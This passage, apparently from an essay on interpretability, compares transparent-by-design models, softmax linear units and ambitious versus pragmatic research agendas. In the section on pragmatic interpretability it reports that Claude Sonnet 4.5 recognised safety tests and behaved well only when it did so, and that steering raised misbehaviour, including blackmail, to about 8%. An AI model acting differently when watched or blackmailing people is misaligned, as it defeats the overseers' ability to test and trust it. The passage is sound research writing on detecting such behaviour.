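Rudin's partial answer is that a lender might refuse loans under any of several hundred conditions, but an applicant needs to see only the one that applied. This works because meeting one condition is enough for a refusal. A transformer adds up contributions from many units, so usually no single unit determines the prediction. Oskin's models had readable units, but the contributions to one prediction were still spread over hundreds of components.

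The meaning of a single part can depend on the rest of the model. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity. A reader who looked only at that weight could draw the wrong conclusion about vaccines.

Lipton also criticizes explanations produced after training, warning that methods designed to satisfy people may produce plausible but misleading accounts. But opaque models may also do more good than transparent ones. A hospital that insists on a transparent model to win doctors' trust might give up accuracy that would have improved patients' care.

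### Hidden features in softmax linear units

Another problem is that a model can satisfy a design constraint while some of its computation moves to where nobody is looking. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, ran into this when they changed the MLPs of ordinary transformers to discourage superposition. They replaced the usual activation function, which determines how strongly each neuron responds, with

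SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

where x is the list of inputs to a layer's neurons.

Suppose a layer has four neurons. A feature that uses one neuron might give the inputs (4, 0, 0, 0), which become about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). A feature of the same overall size that uses all four gives (2, 2, 2, 2), which becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), about a quarter as large as the first output. Training therefore favors giving important features their own neurons.

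With this change alone, the neurons seemed much easier to interpret, but the models performed only as well as ordinary ones 30 to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues then added layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size. Performance recovered, and even a model with 50 billion parameters did about as well as an ordinary one.

The neurons still looked more interpretable. In a blinded test, evaluators spent a minute or two per neuron reading passages that strongly activated it. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of neurons with a plausible meaning rose from about 35% to 60%. In the 64-layer model it rose only from 33% to 42%, a difference of about five neurons in a sample of 60, which could easily be due to chance.

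However, the normalisation also enlarges patterns that the new function has shrunk, so features spread over many neurons can still get through. One researcher checked for this by hand-sorting about a thousand examples from a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Weak activations came from unrelated text much more often after the normalisation than before it. The check was informal and not blinded, but the effect was large.

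Elhage and colleagues suspect that the hidden features are essential to the model's performance and harder to study than those in an ordinary model. Someone who looked only at the activations before normalisation could wrongly believe they had seen everything. The researchers still considered the change an improvement because they understood many more features than before.

They later became more pessimistic about the test itself. A neuron may have one clear meaning when strongly active and several others at lower activation, especially if the design favors clear meanings at high activation. The names given to Oskin's channels and to the prototypes have the same weakness, because they are also based on the strongest activations.

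Something similar may happen in attention, as Meister and colleagues suspected when they made the weights sparser. Researchers therefore need to test the whole computation as well as the part that the design constrains.

### Cost

Training a leading model already cost millions of dollars in 2022. Elhage and colleagues expected it would be hard to persuade a company to spend millions more for the same ability, even if the model were much easier to interpret, so they wanted their design to match ordinary performance. Their change slowed training by less than 1%, so the cost objection does not rule out every design. Companies have also adopted sliding windows, which save money.

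The objection is much stronger against weight-sparse models. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) reports some progress on inherently interpretable models but "no signs" that they will become efficient enough for the strongest models. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025) agrees that weight sparsity cannot itself scale that far. DeepMind and Gao disagree about whether fully understanding a small model is still worth the effort.

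The extra work of building an understandable model matters less for the decisions Rudin has in mind. A court that needs a risk score does not need the most capable language model, and that work is small compared with the harm a bad score can do.

### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

Gao, first author on the weight-sparse study, wants to understand neural networks fully. He compares this to inspecting a running program with a debugger instead of adding print statements and guessing from the output. Behaviour alone may not reveal whether a model is scheming, for example. Gao also expects future systems to differ greatly from current ones, and thinks safety methods are more likely to keep working if researchers know why they work.

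His nearer goal is a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT. Researchers could learn from it how to build an interpretable GPT-2. As evidence of progress, he points out that the indirect-object circuit of 2022 had more than two dozen whole attention heads, while his team now explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen attention channels and neurons. He concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because his team trained new models while the earlier researchers explained an existing one.

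A reader of Gao's post objected that full human understanding is unattainable because a capable model contains more detail about the world than a person can hold in mind. To answer even one question with certainty, a person would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the model that could change the answer. Backup heads make this difficult in practice too. The reader added that if the goal is only to be more reliable than other methods, it is unclear how that goal differs from the pragmatic one.

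Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to reverse-engineer models almost completely but was disappointed with its progress. The team now chooses problems that matter for the safety of future AI and measures progress on "proxy tasks", related problems that researchers can test on current models. It tries the simplest methods first, including ones that don't require looking inside the model.

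The team's main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model appeared never to misbehave in Anthropic's existing safety tests, but it had become much better at recognising them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers took the difference between its activations on a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it while the model ran, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda stresses that ambitious reverse-engineering contributed almost nothing to this result.

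The example also illustrates Gao's worry. According to Google DeepMind, several other subtractions stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test but did not make it blackmail anyone. The measured rate of misbehaviour therefore depends on which subtraction researchers choose, and it is hard to say which rate is right without knowing how each subtraction works.

The team's experience with sparse autoencoders is more mixed. Nanda says they are good at suggesting explanations when researchers don't know what is happening inside a model, but simpler methods do better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. The team also distrusts GPT-2 small, the source of much of the evidence on attention circuits, because findings from it may not apply to the strongest models.

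Some critics think this gives up too much. One commenter on *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* argues that planning research around its likely impact discourages deep discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. But Google DeepMind does not want ambitious work to stop. It describes such work as one bet among several and leaves room for curiosity-driven research, as long as researchers check the results on a real task.

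Barez and colleagues count these as two of six orientations in the field. The other four cover how models develop during training, how to predict and shape that development, how models might explain themselves, and how to automate the research. Barez and colleagues do not rank the six, because the best choice depends on the goal and the available resources.

They suggest that interpretability by design could combine the ambitious and pragmatic approaches, because it makes a practical change to the model to understand its mechanisms. They add that in the short term it may be a separate "Engineering" orientation that treats interpretability as something to optimise. Softmax linear units show the risk of optimising for interpretability, since a model can score better on a measure of it while some of its features become hidden.

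Researchers can build interpretable models without wanting to replace explanation after training. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* calls its approach "a very ambitious bet" and presents it as a complement to analyzing dense models.

### What would count against each position

Rudin's position would be seriously weakened if, for some important decisions, no interpretable model came close to the accuracy of an opaque one. Rudin has worked on many applications in healthcare, criminal justice and finance without finding such a case. A weaker version of the proposed rule would help find any such cases, because it would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate interpretable ones are on the same task.

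For the ambitious position, Gao proposes two kinds of test. One replaces a feature's real activations with those its written explanation predicts, and checks whether the model still performs well. The other, causal scrubbing, swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the proposed circuit implies the swap should make no difference. Every current method scores zero on the strictest tests Gao can think of, so researchers use weaker tests and try to work up to stricter ones.

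Gao gives no date or result that would make him abandon the goal, and admits it may be impossible. The clearest evidence against it would be years of work on small models without progress on stricter tests. The results so far are mixed. Drori used a nonsense task to show that pruning can find a circuit for something the model never learned. But Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim could explain a larger share of individual weights in sparse models than in dense ones.

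Google DeepMind wants to judge ambitious interpretability work by its results on tasks, not by how accurately it reconstructs a model's activations. It would have reason to reconsider if a method from that work clearly beat prompting, steering and other simple techniques on a problem that matters for safety. An interpretable design that required little enough compute to be practical for the strongest models would remove its main objection to building interpretability into models.
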